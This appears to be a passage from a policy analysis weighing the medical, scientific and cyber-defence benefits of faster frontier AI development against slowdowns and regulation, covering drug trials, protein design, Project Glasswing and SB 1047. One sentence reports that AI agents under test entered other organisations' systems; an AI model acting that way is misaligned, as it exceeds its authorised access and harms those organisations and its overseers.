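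*How to improve R&D productivity* (Paul et al., 2010) estimates how long each stage usually takes and how many candidates pass it. The first row of the table combines three of these stages.

| Stage | Usual time | Share that pass | What a better model could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a good molecule for a chosen target | 4.5 years | 51% | Shorten the search greatly |
| Tests in cells and animals | 1 year | 69% | Predict some toxic effects earlier |
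| Phase I: safety in a small group | 1.5 years | 54% | Propose safer molecules |
| Phase II: first real test of whether it works | 2.5 years | 34% | Choose better targets and suitable patients |
| Phase III: large comparative trial | 2.5 years | 70% | Speed up recruitment and analysis |
| Review by the regulator | 1.5 years | 91% | Speed up the paperwork |

The total is 13.5 years, in line with the 12 to 15 years given in Axios' *OpenAI lobbies for expanded AI role in life sciences* (2026). If AI found the molecule instantly, the drug would still take nine years. Axios also cites an estimate that AI tools could shorten the clinical phases by more than 20 percent. By Paul and colleagues' figures, shortening the three phases by 20 percent would save another 1.3 years.

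A better model could do more by preventing failures. On these figures, only about 12 percent of drugs that enter Phase I reach the market, and a later study by the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, a trade group, put the share at 7.9 percent for 2011–2020. Phase II has the lowest pass rate, largely because many drugs hit a target that turns out not to matter much to the disease. If better choices of target doubled that rate, the same number of trials would produce twice as many drugs.

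AI has not yet clearly raised drugs' success rates beyond Phase I trials. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) found that 21 of 24 AI-discovered molecules had passed Phase I, far above the usual rate. Only 4 of 10 had passed Phase II, close to the usual rate, though ten drugs are too few for a firm conclusion.

As of October 2026, the FDA had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026). IntuitionLabs also cites an analysis that counted 117 AI-enabled treatments in human trials, of which 60 had completed Phase I and 8 had completed Phase II. Many of the others are still in progress, so these counts do not show how many treatments failed. The first approval may go to Takeda's psoriasis drug zasocitinib, which beat an approved rival in a Phase III trial in June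 2026. Its status as an AI drug is doubtful, because IntuitionLabs traces its origin to physics-based calculations.

Long drug trials do not by themselves reduce the harm from delaying AI, because a molecule discovered a year late still reaches patients a year late, unless it would have had to wait for testing anyway. But long trials make promises of cures within a few years hard to believe, and they mean that many people who are now ill will die before any new drug arrives, whether or not AI development is paused.

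In some fields, candidates designed by AI already seem to be waiting for tests. *Generative AI comes up with novel antibiotic structures* (Breindl, 2025) reports that a specialised model at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed more than 10 million antibiotic structures, of which the researchers tested two dozen. Specialised models called Evo 1 and Evo 2 have designed complete genomes for viruses that attack bacteria. CAS, a chemical information service, says that building and screening such designs is now a bigger obstacle than computing them. In these fields, a next model that only proposed more candidates would add to the number waiting, but one that could pick the two dozen most likely to succeed would help patients sooner, and delaying it could lead to deaths.

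### General models in clinics and laboratories

Most of the evidence from clinics concerns models that are no longer new. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) studied 39,849 visits to clinics in Nairobi. Some clinicians had a tool that warned them of possible mistakes, using GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in May 2024. They made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors than colleagues without it. The study found no clear difference in whether patients later felt better.

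*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh et al., 2024) describes a trial that randomly assigned 50 doctors to work through difficult cases with or without GPT-4. Doctors with the model scored 76 percent and the others 74 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. Yet GPT-4 on its own scored about 16 points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors failed to use knowledge the model already had, so a better interface or training in how to use the model might have helped them more than a newer model.

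Still, a long halt in 2023 might have delayed the Nairobi tool, since GPT-4o was cheap and fast enough for a busy clinic about two years after GPT-4 first appeared. By the same reasoning, a slowdown that began in 2026 would affect clinics around 2028.

Protein design gives stronger evidence for recent models. In Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026), two versions of Claude, the company's general-purpose model, designed small proteins that attach to a chosen target, an early step in making some drugs. The models succeeded for 14 of 15 targets, each of which may take a specialist weeks or months. Between 22 and 35 percent of the designs worked, compared with 10 to 15 percent in a typical project.

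Outside laboratories made and tested the proteins, which makes the result more credible than a company's score on its own test. But The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that nobody outside Anthropic has reviewed the analysis. The targets came from earlier public competitions, according to Adaptyv Bio, one of the laboratories, so good designs for some of them may already have been public.

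eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* (2026) explains that Claude got these results by running existing open-source design programs. The general model did the work of a skilled operator, while specialised systems did much of the design. Anthropic has also found that a better tool for retrieving biological data raised its agents' accuracy to nearly 100 percent without a better model. Jonah Cool, who works on life sciences at Anthropic, told Fortune (2026) that AlphaFold, a specialised system that predicts protein structures, was "incredible", but that the company wanted to put AI into scientists' daily work.

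Scientists may not be able to use a better model for protein design even after its release. When Anthropic published the protein results, it was still blocking protein design on Claude Fable 5, its most capable model, because the same capability could help someone make a biological weapon. Researchers who wanted to design a protein had to use a less capable model or wait for Anthropic to vet them. Better safeguards might let scientists benefit from AI protein design sooner than a better model would.

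In mathematics, general models have sometimes overtaken specialised ones. Two specialised Google DeepMind systems solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. A year later, a general-purpose model from the same company solved five, and the contest's coordinators marked its answers. OpenAI has since claimed to have solved a long-standing research problem. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a reprint from The New York Times, reports that a leading mathematician had been using the company's AI to work towards a solution for some time. That complaint is about who deserves credit for the solution. Other mathematicians, or a program that checks proofs line by line, can establish whether a proof is correct without a trial or a laboratory. Progress in mathematics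 can therefore depend heavily on frontier development and face few other bottlenecks, although new theorems rarely benefit patients.

### The disputed enzyme discovery

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had "autonomously discovered" an enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. About 950 Claude agents, copies of the model that plan and carry out tasks, spent 21 hours looking for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* (Goel, 2026) reported that they examined more than 200,000 of these enzymes and narrowed about 3,500 candidates to 20. One agent noticed evenly spaced DNA repeats beside the gene for one of the enzymes. The pattern resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists adapted to edit genes.

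Earlier studies had identified the enzyme itself. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* reports Anthropic's view that Claude was the first to recognise the repeats and another protein as parts of a larger system. The company's scientists found in the laboratory that the repeats produce a series of short RNAs. They do not know what the system does, and they published the work without peer review. Amodei called the finding "preliminary" but told the UN Security Council that it could have applications in gene therapy, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*.

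Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his group had been studying the same system for four years. He came across the enzymes in 2022, and a 2023 patent filing that includes them lists him as a co-inventor. He said his group had recognised the repeats more than a year before Anthropic did. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, told the newspaper that he and others had known of the work for years.

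Mestre's group had not published its work on the system, but it had used Claude throughout and had shown Claude drafts and data. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user's conversations, that its biologists could not see them, and that it knew of no earlier publication on the system. In *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, a CNN report carried by Scripps News, Mestre said he could not show that the company had taken his work. He thought it more likely that the search had relied on more existing knowledge and human direction than "autonomous discovery" suggests. In Sabah's *Yapay zekadan "çalıntı bilimsel keşif" iddiası* (2026), he added that Claude had worked on a narrow question with data prepared by experts. Anthropic's scientists had given the agents five example enzymes and did not publish their exact instructions.

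If Mestre's dates are right, biologists found this system without the newest model, though older models helped. Claude may still have found it independently and much faster, since Anthropic says such a search would take an experienced scientist weeks or months. In that case, the new model saved weeks or months at the start of a project that may need years of experiments. If information from Mestre's drafts reached the model, even that saving is uncertain.

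Biologists outside the dispute also expect most of the work to come later. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London told CNN that an AI choosing for itself what was interesting was a real change, but that most of the work is in turning an interesting pattern into useful knowledge. Yuval Elani of Imperial College London said robots are not close to doing the fiddly experiments that a good student manages almost by instinct. A more capable language model would not solve that problem by itself.

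### A century of biology in a decade

The strongest argument that the benefits depend on frontier development concerns AI far more capable than today's. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Amodei imagines millions of copies of a model smarter than a Nobel prizewinner in most fields. He predicts such AI could achieve in five to ten years what human biologists would otherwise achieve in 50 to 100. Specialised systems could hardly substitute for it, because he expects it to do everything a biologist does, from choosing questions to designing and directing experiments.

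Amodei argues that a small number of discoveries, such as CRISPR and cheap genome sequencing, drive much of the progress in biology. Few people make these discoveries, which often could have come much sooner. Scientists knew of CRISPR repeats in the 1980s but took about 25 more years to turn them into a gene-editing tool. If a shortage of insight caused such gaps, a large supply of brilliant researchers could close many of them at once, and Amodei thinks such discoveries could come at least ten times as fast.

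He doesn't think intelligence removes every limit. Cells and animals grow at their own speed, some questions need data that nobody has collected, and laws and habits slow the use of new methods. He therefore predicts a tenfold acceleration instead of a hundredfold one.

He also has an answer about clinical trials, which is that they are slow partly because most new drugs barely work. The mathematics supports him up to a point. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drug's effect, a simple trial needs roughly

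patients per group = 16 × (σ ÷ δ)²

where δ is the average improvement and σ measures how much results vary between patients. If the improvement is a quarter of σ, each group needs 256 patients. If it is half of σ, 64 are enough. A drug that works twice as well therefore needs a trial a quarter of the size, which can recruit its patients much sooner. Amodei cites the Covid-19 vaccines, which went from first trials to authorisation within a year.

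But a smaller trial may still have to run for as long. Trials in pulmonary fibrosis usually measure how much lung capacity patients lose over 52 weeks, and a treatment to slow ageing might need many years. In the Covid vaccine trials, researchers soon saw a difference between the groups because infections were common. The prediction also depends on a lack of insight causing most failures. If biologists mainly lack data about human bodies, better reasoning would help less until somebody had done the experiments.

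If Amodei is right, this benefit does depend on frontier development, and delaying the AI would delay treatments by nearly as long. But if the AI he describes would need four years to develop a treatment that would take human scientists 40, a one-year pause would make patients wait five years, and only a permanent ban would make them wait the full 40.

### Specialised tools without faster general models

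Some opponents of rapid frontier development propose keeping most of the benefits by building a different kind of AI. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, argues that the danger lies in systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy. He wants governments to prevent the most powerful such systems while companies build "Tool AI" that lacks at least one of the three. He suggests limiting the computation used to train any model to about 10^27 operations.

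Specialised biology models can be trained with far less computation than such a limit would allow. Evo 2, one of the largest biological models, has 40 billion parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns) and trained on about 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. The usual rule of six operations per parameter per letter puts its training at about 2.2 × 10^24 operations, around 1/450 of Aguirre's limit. Rentosertib, AlphaFold and nearly all of Townhall's devices would also have been possible under his plan.

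Relying on specialized models would work less well for problems that lack good data. AlphaFold learned from protein structures that laboratories had collected over decades, and few questions in medicine have a comparable dataset. A general model can combine scattered papers, write a new program and suggest an experiment when no such dataset exists. But the line between specialized and general models could be hard to draw. OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind, which Gaulin's *OpenAI Launches GPT-Rosalind to Accelerate Research and Drug Discovery* describes as a frontier reasoning model for biology, serves one field but works much as a general model does.

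Specialised tools can also be dangerous. A system that designs viruses to attack bacteria might also be used to design viruses that attack people. For this reason, Evo 2's developers excluded viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms from its training data. Aguirre's limit would not cover such a system, so governments would need separate rules for biological tools.

A slowdown is much milder than his plan, and scientists would keep every general model already on the market. Many of the gains from those models are still to come, because most hospitals and laboratories have only begun to use them.

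## Defensive uses as a reason for speed

A cancer drug works just as well if an enemy has it too, but a model that finds software flaws protects a hospital only if the hospital repairs its flaws before an attacker uses them. If the hospital and the attacker get a better model on the same day, the hospital may be no safer than before, and could even be in more danger, because the attacker needs only one flaw while the hospital has to repair them all.

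The defensive argument for speed is that criminals and hostile states will get capable models whatever responsible developers do, so defenders need better ones first. On this view, slowing responsible developers helps attackers by giving defenders less time. The argument doesn't depend on forecasts about cures or clinical trials, but it holds only if attackers' progress doesn't speed up and slow down with defenders' progress.

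### The defenders' lead and the time for repairs

Suppose defenders get a new model in April and attackers get a comparable one in October, which gives defenders a lead of six months. Suppose also that defenders need nine months to find the flaws that the model can reveal, repair them and install the repairs. They finish in January, so attackers have three months in which to use the remaining flaws. In general:

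months exposed = repair time − defenders' lead

If the lead is longer than the repair time, there is no exposure. The table shows how speed, delay and other changes affect the result.

| What changes | Defenders get the model | Attackers get one like it | Repairs finish | Months exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | April | October | January | 3 |
| Leading developer is 3 months faster; attackers' date stays the same | January | October | October | 0 |
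| Leading developer is 3 months faster; so are attackers | January | July | October | 3 |
| Leading developer is 3 months slower; attackers' date stays the same | July | October | April | 6 |
| Everyone is 3 months slower | July | January | April | 3 |
| Public release comes 3 months later; defenders keep early access | April | January | January | 0 |
| Repairs take 6 months instead of 9 | April | October | October | 0 |

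Speed removes the exposure if the attackers' date stays the same, as it might if a hostile state were training its own model on its own schedule. It only moves both dates forward if attackers get their model from the leading developer, whether they use the public version, steal it or copy the methods behind it. Most cases probably lie in between. If each month of extra speed brings the attackers' date forward by k months, then:

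change in lead = (1 − k) × months of extra speed

The same k applies to a slowdown. A three-month slowdown shortens defenders' lead by three months if k is 0 and leaves it unchanged if k is 1. So anyone who says that slowing responsible developers helps attackers is assuming that k is well below 1.

Nobody has measured k, but *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) gives several reasons to think capabilities spread quickly. Meta's LLaMA model leaked in March 2023, and intruders obtained internal details of OpenAI's work the same year. The cost of training a model as good as GPT-3 fell from $4.6 million in 2020 to $450,000 in 2022. A developer can lower k by guarding its model well, and a government can help, without either speeding up development.

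Giving defenders early access to a model can help them more than faster development. If attackers would otherwise use the public version, each month that the developer delays its release adds a full month to the defenders' lead. Delay stops working once another developer releases a comparable model, so a restricted release usually gives defenders only limited extra time. Faster repairs help regardless of what other developers do.

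Real models also arrive one after another. If a new one appears every three months and reveals flaws that take nine months to repair, defenders may never catch up, and faster development adds to the backlog. But a better model might shorten the repair time by writing reliable repairs, which would be a good reason for speed even if k were 1. The timeline also depends on a model being harmless while only defenders have it. That is doubtful because AI agents under test at OpenAI and Anthropic entered other organisations' systems in 2026.

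### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic tried the early-access approach in April 2026. It withheld its newest model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public and gave it to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. The programme's page, *Claude Project Glasswing*, describes this as a "head start" for defenders. Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model rather than a specialised security tool, and Anthropic says the model's skill at security came directly from its skill at understanding and changing complex software.

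That skill was also the reason Anthropic restricted the release, since a model that can find flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, said no company yet had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such models. It expected many other developers to have similar models soon. On the day of the announcement, the independent software developer Willison agreed in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026) that the software industry needed time to prepare.

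In about a month, Anthropic and its partners found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical in severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier Claude model. The increase suggests the benefit depended heavily on the newer model, although Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time.

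The security specialist Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, rejects the claim that Mythos finds flaws better than other models. Anthropic says that publicly available models can find many flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones. Business customers used one of these models, Claude Opus 4.7, to repair more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. They could work quickly because the code was their own.

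Repairs have gone much more slowly in open-source software, whose code anyone may use and which often depends on volunteers. On 22 May, Anthropic's public dashboard showed that the company had reported 1,596 flaws to the software's maintainers, who had fixed 97, as recorded by the security project Openwall (2026). By 2 November, according to Anthropic (2026), it had reported 5,087 flaws and maintainers had fixed 629, or 12 percent. Its models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws in all, most of which no outside firm had checked.

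In May, Anthropic could reasonably say that most reports were too recent for the flaws to have been fixed. That explains less of the November total, because even if all 629 fixes were for flaws Anthropic had reported by 22 May, they would cover only about two-fifths of those reports. The true share could be somewhat higher, since maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. *About this dashboard* (Anthropic, 2026) also says that many of Anthropic's reports turned out to be duplicates, which it has stopped counting.

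The number of fixes is in doubt. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) found that one set of figures on Anthropic's site in September showed 421 fixes and another showed 202. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells security data. In *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, Poireault (2026) reported that the count had reached only 217 by November. Garrity also found that Claude had rated 91.5 percent of a sample of flaws as high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 percent. In 18 cases, the flaw had been fixed before Anthropic reported it, so the new model did not make defenders any safer in those cases.

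Anthropic agrees that the pace of fixing flaws now depends on people's capacity to check, report and repair them, not on finding them. Some maintainers asked it to send reports more slowly. A model better at finding flaws would have lengthened their queue. Anthropic's initial commitments favoured access to the model over repair, with up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. Credits can also pay for AI-written repairs, but people still have to check them.

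A flaw also stays dangerous after the maintainers have fixed it, until users install the fix. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) describes a serious Linux flaw that the central developers fixed in mid-October. Ubuntu and Red Hat, two of the most widely used versions, still lacked the fix on 31 October. Installing fixes is becoming more urgent, because a published fix can show attackers what was wrong. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) reports Google's finding that at least one group of attackers can now turn a new fix into a working attack without human help. The group may not need a model as capable as Mythos for this, because the fix already points to the flaw.

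Some defenders are responding by trying to shorten the repair time. Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, now lets paying customers install repairs written by AI agents before its engineers have finished checking them. Customers get the repairs sooner but take on more risk that one is faulty.

### OpenAI's Daybreak programme

OpenAI's Daybreak programme also gives defenders controlled access, but the company wants to reach many more of them. CyberScoop quotes OpenAI as saying it isn't "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". A small hospital may need protection as much as Microsoft does, though the hospital also benefits when Microsoft fixes software the hospital uses. Davison (2026), in *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach*, reported in June that Anthropic was also admitting more organisations, and Poireault puts the number added at 150.

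OpenAI still restricts its most capable security models. CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Daybreak will expand to offer specialized cyber services* describes two levels of access, Blue and Red, and partnerships with 16 security companies. Blue covers most defensive work, while Red is for more sensitive work, such as testing a client's defences with the client's permission. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) explains that the partners use the models on their customers' behalf, so customers never get direct access. Safeguards can include identity checks, limits on what a partner may test, and human oversight.

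OpenAI's announcement makes the point about repairs that Anthropic's figures illustrate: "A vulnerability report does not protect an organization." OpenAI therefore presents its partners as able to install repairs as well as find flaws, but it gives no count of either. ITPro reports that more than 30 open-source projects have joined Patch the Planet, OpenAI's scheme to help maintainers turn findings into fixes. *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders' Hands* (Mboizi, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI committed $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support. OpenAI wants defenders to use the money within six months, which fits the view that their lead will be short.

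Both programmes count in favour of building capable models, since neither company could have offered defenders a model it hadn't trained. They are weaker evidence against rules on release. If a law had required Anthropic to pass a safety test before selling Mythos Preview to the public, but had let selected defenders use it in the meantime, the first months of Glasswing could have gone ahead much as they did. A ban on training would have prevented Glasswing and left defenders worse off, unless it also stopped attackers from getting a comparable model.

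### Biological and military defence

Repairs usually take much longer in biology than in software. A company can send a software fix to millions of computers in a day, but a new vaccine needs tests, factories and people to give the injections. Even the Covid-19 vaccines took most of a year. A lead of a few months would therefore do little good if defenders waited for an attack before starting work. Defences that work against many diseases are more useful because people can put them in place in advance. Examples include better ventilation, stocks of masks and routine testing of sewage for new pathogens, none of which needs a frontier model.

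AI could help design vaccines or detect outbreaks earlier. But the same biological knowledge can help an attacker, which is why Anthropic restricted protein design on its most capable model. As with software, giving defenders early access may be worth more than a faster public release.

Military advantage is even more clearly relative. If two rival armies both use AI to plan operations faster, they may be no safer, and their commanders have less time to prevent a mistake from becoming a war. Supporters of speed reply that a country with a clear advantage can deter an attack without fighting. That may be true while the advantage lasts, but a rival that expects to fall behind has a reason to speed up or to act early. Some military uses are more like a cure. Reducing deaths from friendly fire, one of Andreessen's examples, would be good whichever army did it.

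### Buterin's case for favouring defence

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argued for speeding up technology selectively in *My techno-optimism* (2023), an essay published about six weeks after Andreessen's manifesto. He agrees with Andreessen that delaying technology usually does great harm. But he thinks the direction of progress matters as well as its speed, and that people should deliberately favour technologies that make it easier to defend than to attack. He doesn't expect the pursuit of profit alone to lead people to those technologies.

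Buterin calls this approach "d/acc", where the "d" stands for defence, among other things, and "acc" for acceleration. His examples include cleaner indoor air, early detection of epidemics, and software that can be mathematically proven to do what its developers intended. Such a proof is far more useful to the owner of a system than to an intruder. Buterin also wants defences that don't give one government or company control over everyone else, so he might object to a few developers deciding who may use the best security models.

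Buterin's approach suits specialised defensive tools, but general-purpose models are harder to classify as defensive or offensive. Anthropic could not easily have trained Mythos Preview to repair complex software without also making it better at finding flaws an attacker could exploit. The developer of such a model can choose who gets access first and which uses to support, but has less control over what the model can do. Supporters of speed can add that some of Buterin's examples may need frontier models, because proving a large program correct takes an enormous amount of expert work.

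Buterin argues for defensive technology but still accepts some limits on AI. In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), he favoured making developers and users legally liable for harm. If that proved too weak, his next choice would be a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years at a critical moment. He thought the world could use this time to prepare. Glasswing's partners used their early access in the same way.

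### Whether less regulation brings security

Many politicians and companies that invoke security want less regulation as well as more speed. Abiri, a law professor, calls their position the "Regulation Sacrifice", the view that developing AI a month sooner adds more to national security than oversight could by reducing risk. He argues that this is true only if a lead lasts, if rules slow developers substantially, and if the gains from being first exceed the new dangers.

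He doubts that a lead in AI would last. On a site where users compare chatbots, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. Yet in 2024, private investment in AI was more than ten times as high in the United States as in China.

His evidence that rules need not slow developers is weaker. He notes that the FDA's median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress reformed the process. This shows that a regulator can become faster, but a drug that needed no review would reach the market even sooner. Abiri mentions that a Chinese security assessment held back Baidu's chatbot for about six months, which would use up the entire lead in the example above. He acknowledges that badly designed rules can be costly, citing American banking law, but argues that good rules can avoid most of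 the delay.

To judge whether deregulation makes a country safer, Abiri uses three time horizons from Amodei's testimony to the Senate in July 2023.

- **Near term, about a year:** the main dangers are disinformation and cyberattacks. Abiri wants labels that show where an image came from, disclosure of how platforms promote content, and legal liability. Deregulation would remove these protections while attackers kept their tools.
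- **Medium term, one to three years:** AI could let more people misuse biology. Without checks on DNA orders and tests of new models, dangerous capabilities would spread to more groups.
- **Long term, beyond three years:** companies and countries might race to deploy AI that nobody can control. A lead over an enemy gives no protection if the danger comes from the leader's own system.

Abiri's near-term case concerns disinformation much more than software flaws, and a rule on labelling images would hardly slow frontier development. Someone could also accept checks on DNA orders and still want companies to build better models as fast as possible. Abiri therefore gives good reasons to keep particular safeguards, but only his long-term case is a direct argument against faster development.

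Supporters of speed can reply that a lead only has to last until the repairs are done, not for years. Abiri accepts that giving up regulation might be rational if a year of superiority let a country secure its critical infrastructure. Supporters can also say that a narrow lead is a reason to hurry, because even a short delay would lose it. And a country with more computing power can run more copies of a model in its defence, even when its rivals have an equally good model. By Abiri's figures, the United States has about ten times as much AI computing capacity as China.

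Another reply is that a country's laws don't bind attackers abroad. Amodei told the Senate in 2023 that a pause in American development would only hand power to adversaries. US Vice President JD Vance warned in Paris in February 2025 that authoritarian states were using AI to strengthen their armies and spy agencies, and that excessive regulation could kill the industry. These are serious objections to a long pause by one country, but weaker objections to a delay in public release, because defenders can use a new model while everyone else waits for it.

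## Medical and scientific benefits in debates over AI laws

Politicians often mention cures when they discuss AI, but this isn't evidence that the hope of cures has stopped or weakened a law. A senator might praise AI's medical promise and then vote for strict rules. Another might oppose the same rules because of competition with China, but talk about cancer because voters care more about it.

### Three tests of influence

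If the argument from benefits influenced a decision, at least some of the following should be true.

1. Advocates relied on it. Companies or trade groups gave a medical or scientific benefit as a main reason to reject or weaken the law, and didn't just mention it in passing.
2. Decision-makers repeated it when they explained their decision, for instance in a veto message.
3. The final text changed to match it, for instance through an exemption for medical research or medical devices.

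The third test best separates concern for patients from a general dislike of regulation. An exemption for cancer research should satisfy someone whose only worry is a delay to that research, but not someone who wants fewer rules for every developer.

None of the tests can establish a motive. A governor who fears that a bill will eliminate jobs in the state may talk about saving lives instead. A lobbyist might also persuade a legislator in private, leaving no public record. The table gives the results for four cases.

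| Case | Did advocates rely on the benefit? | Did decision-makers repeat it? | Did the text change to match? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Senate hearings on AI oversight, 2023–2024 | Yes, in general terms | Yes, but not as a reason to avoid regulation | There was no bill to change | No law |
| SB 1047, California's bill on the largest models, 2024 | Hardly | Only as "the public good" | No medical exemption | Vetoed |
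| Federal ban on state AI laws, 2025 | Not as a main argument | Not as a main reason | No; the exemptions concerned children and performers | Senate removed it, 99–1 |
| EU Digital Omnibus, which postpones parts of the AI Act, 2026 | Yes, makers of medical devices did | Partly | Later deadlines for devices, but also for other products | Passed |

### The Senate hearings of 2023 and 2024

A Senate Judiciary subcommittee held six hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, went through about 15 hours of testimony and grouped the statements by theme. She looked for ideas that industry witnesses put forward and senators took up, and found three: that AI will bring tremendous benefits, that nobody can stop its development, and that American companies must lead it to protect the country's interests and values.

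The claims about benefits were large and mostly about the future. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said his company was building tools that might one day help cure cancer and address climate change, and added, "Our current systems aren't yet capable of doing these things." William Dally, chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, expected AI to revolutionise many fields, including health care, medicine, research and cybersecurity. The computer scientist Stuart Russell estimated that human-level general AI would be worth at least $14 quadrillion.

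Senators repeated some of these claims. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, named "curing cancer, treating diseases" among AI's "enormously productive uses". Dick Durbin, who chaired the full committee, said drug companies could use AI to find new candidates for treatments. Leach complains that senators often dropped the qualifications industry witnesses had started with. The complaint fits Blumenthal, who called curing cancer a use of AI two months after Altman had said it wasn't one yet, but it is less fair to Durbin, who described something drug companies could already try.

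Blumenthal also remarked that participants at that hearing hadn't talked much about these uses. Leach chose representative quotations and did not count how often each theme came up, so her analysis can't show whether benefits were more prominent than China or the risks. She also writes that participants overwhelmingly represented the technology industry, but in her table of 21 witnesses she classes only eight simply as industry and five more as partly or formerly industry.

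Her larger claim is that the promise of benefits makes any harm from AI seem worth accepting, so legislators never seriously consider limits. The quotations give only weak support for this. Blumenthal dismissed a pause because he didn't think it would happen when companies were in a "gold rush". He did not say that a pause would lead to deaths. In September 2023 he and the Republican senator Josh Hawley proposed that an independent body license companies developing the most advanced models, which would have been much stricter than the transparency laws that states later passed. Altman had suggested licensing at the first hearing, and Russell had signed the open letter calling for a six-month pause.

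In these hearings, the people who described the largest benefits often wanted regulation too. Congress passed no law based on the licensing proposal, but little in the hearings suggests that hopes for medical benefits prevented one.

### What local officials expected

Survey evidence suggests that many local politicians in the US did not expect AI to improve health. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed 524 elected officials from counties, cities and townships in spring 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and 504 in May and June 2023. For the years 2025 to 2050, 55 percent expected AI to worsen people's physical health and 25 percent expected it to improve it. Some may have been thinking of excessive screen time rather than new drugs.

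The officials were more hopeful about innovation in the United States, and 62 percent thought AI would help it. But support for regulating AI rose from 56 to 74 percent between the two surveys, so many officials must have expected AI to help innovation and still wanted the government to regulate it. Support for regulation rose from 43 to 68 percent among Republicans and from 75 to 84 percent among Democrats.

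The two parties expected fairly similar effects from AI but differed more over what the government should do about it. This is evidence against the idea that officials oppose regulation mainly because they expect more benefits from AI. If that were the main reason, Republicans, who supported regulation less, should also have been clearly more optimistic.

The second survey took place a few months after the release of GPT-4, and attitudes may have changed a great deal since. The officials sat on bodies that don't make laws about frontier models, and more than half said they knew too little to make decisions about AI. The survey had no question about whether companies should develop AI faster.

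### SB 1047 and medical research

California's SB 1047, written by state senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, was the first major test of whether a state would regulate frontier development. The state Senate passed the final version by 29 votes to 9, according to *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, published by his office.

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, pay for a yearly audit and report dangerous incidents. They would have been barred from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

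The bill would have covered few of the medical uses raised in this debate. The biological model Evo 2, for instance, was trained with about one forty-fifth of the computation at which the bill began to apply. A hospital using a general-purpose model would not have counted as a developer, and it could have spent up to $10 million adapting the model before any duties applied.

The bill could have delayed future general-purpose models, but probably not for long. As Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, the bill had no licensing system, and companies would not have needed an agency's permission to train a model. A long delay would most likely have come from the ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk, and would have affected the models that most worried the bill's supporters.

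Opponents rarely argued that the bill put cures at risk, though they still could have. OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener that national security was a matter for the federal government, that a "patchwork of state laws" would hinder innovation, and that engineers and entrepreneurs might leave California. It wanted the United States to keep its advantage over China. It described the benefits as "economic and educational" and did not mention medicine.

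Andreessen Horowitz (2024), Marc Andreessen's investment firm, began its letter opposing the bill with seven objections, none of them medical. They concerned costs to start-ups, criminal penalties, new liability, California's economy, vague wording, the shutdown requirement and unfair treatment of open models, which anyone may download and change. The firm mentioned AI's "broad social benefits" while arguing that the bill mostly repeated existing laws against weapons and cyberattacks, and so imposed burdens with little benefit. Ten months earlier, Andreessen had called slowing AI a form of murder, but his firm made no similar claim in its opening objections to this specific bill.

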